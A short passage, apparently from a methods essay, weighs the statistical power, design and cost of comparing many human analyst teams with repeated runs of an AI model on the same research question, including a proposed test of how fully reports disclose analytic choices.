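The small number of human analyses limits what such an experiment could detect. Six of the 16 groups (38%) used a wholly or partly cross-sectional design. With 16 human analyses and 50 runs of one model, the model's share would have to differ from the human share by more than about 27 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Running the model thousands of times would lower that threshold only to about 24 points, while having 60 human teams and 50 runs would lower it to about 18.

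Every analyst, human or AI, would submit code, a report and a list of the people included. The organisers could then run one standard model on every analyst's cohort, and every analyst's model on one standard cohort, to see whether the choice of cohort or model changes the estimate more. To test disclosure, they could give each report without its code to a new analyst and ask them to reproduce the estimate. Omissions would then be measured by how far they shift the new analyst's result, so an unmentioned rounding rule would hardly matter but an unmentioned exclusion might.

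Cost may help explain why nobody has done this. Running the original question 150 times would cost about $250 at the $1.68 a run that Miao and colleagues paid. Another 44 human teams would cost €132,000 at the €3,000 offered for each analysis in the marriage study.
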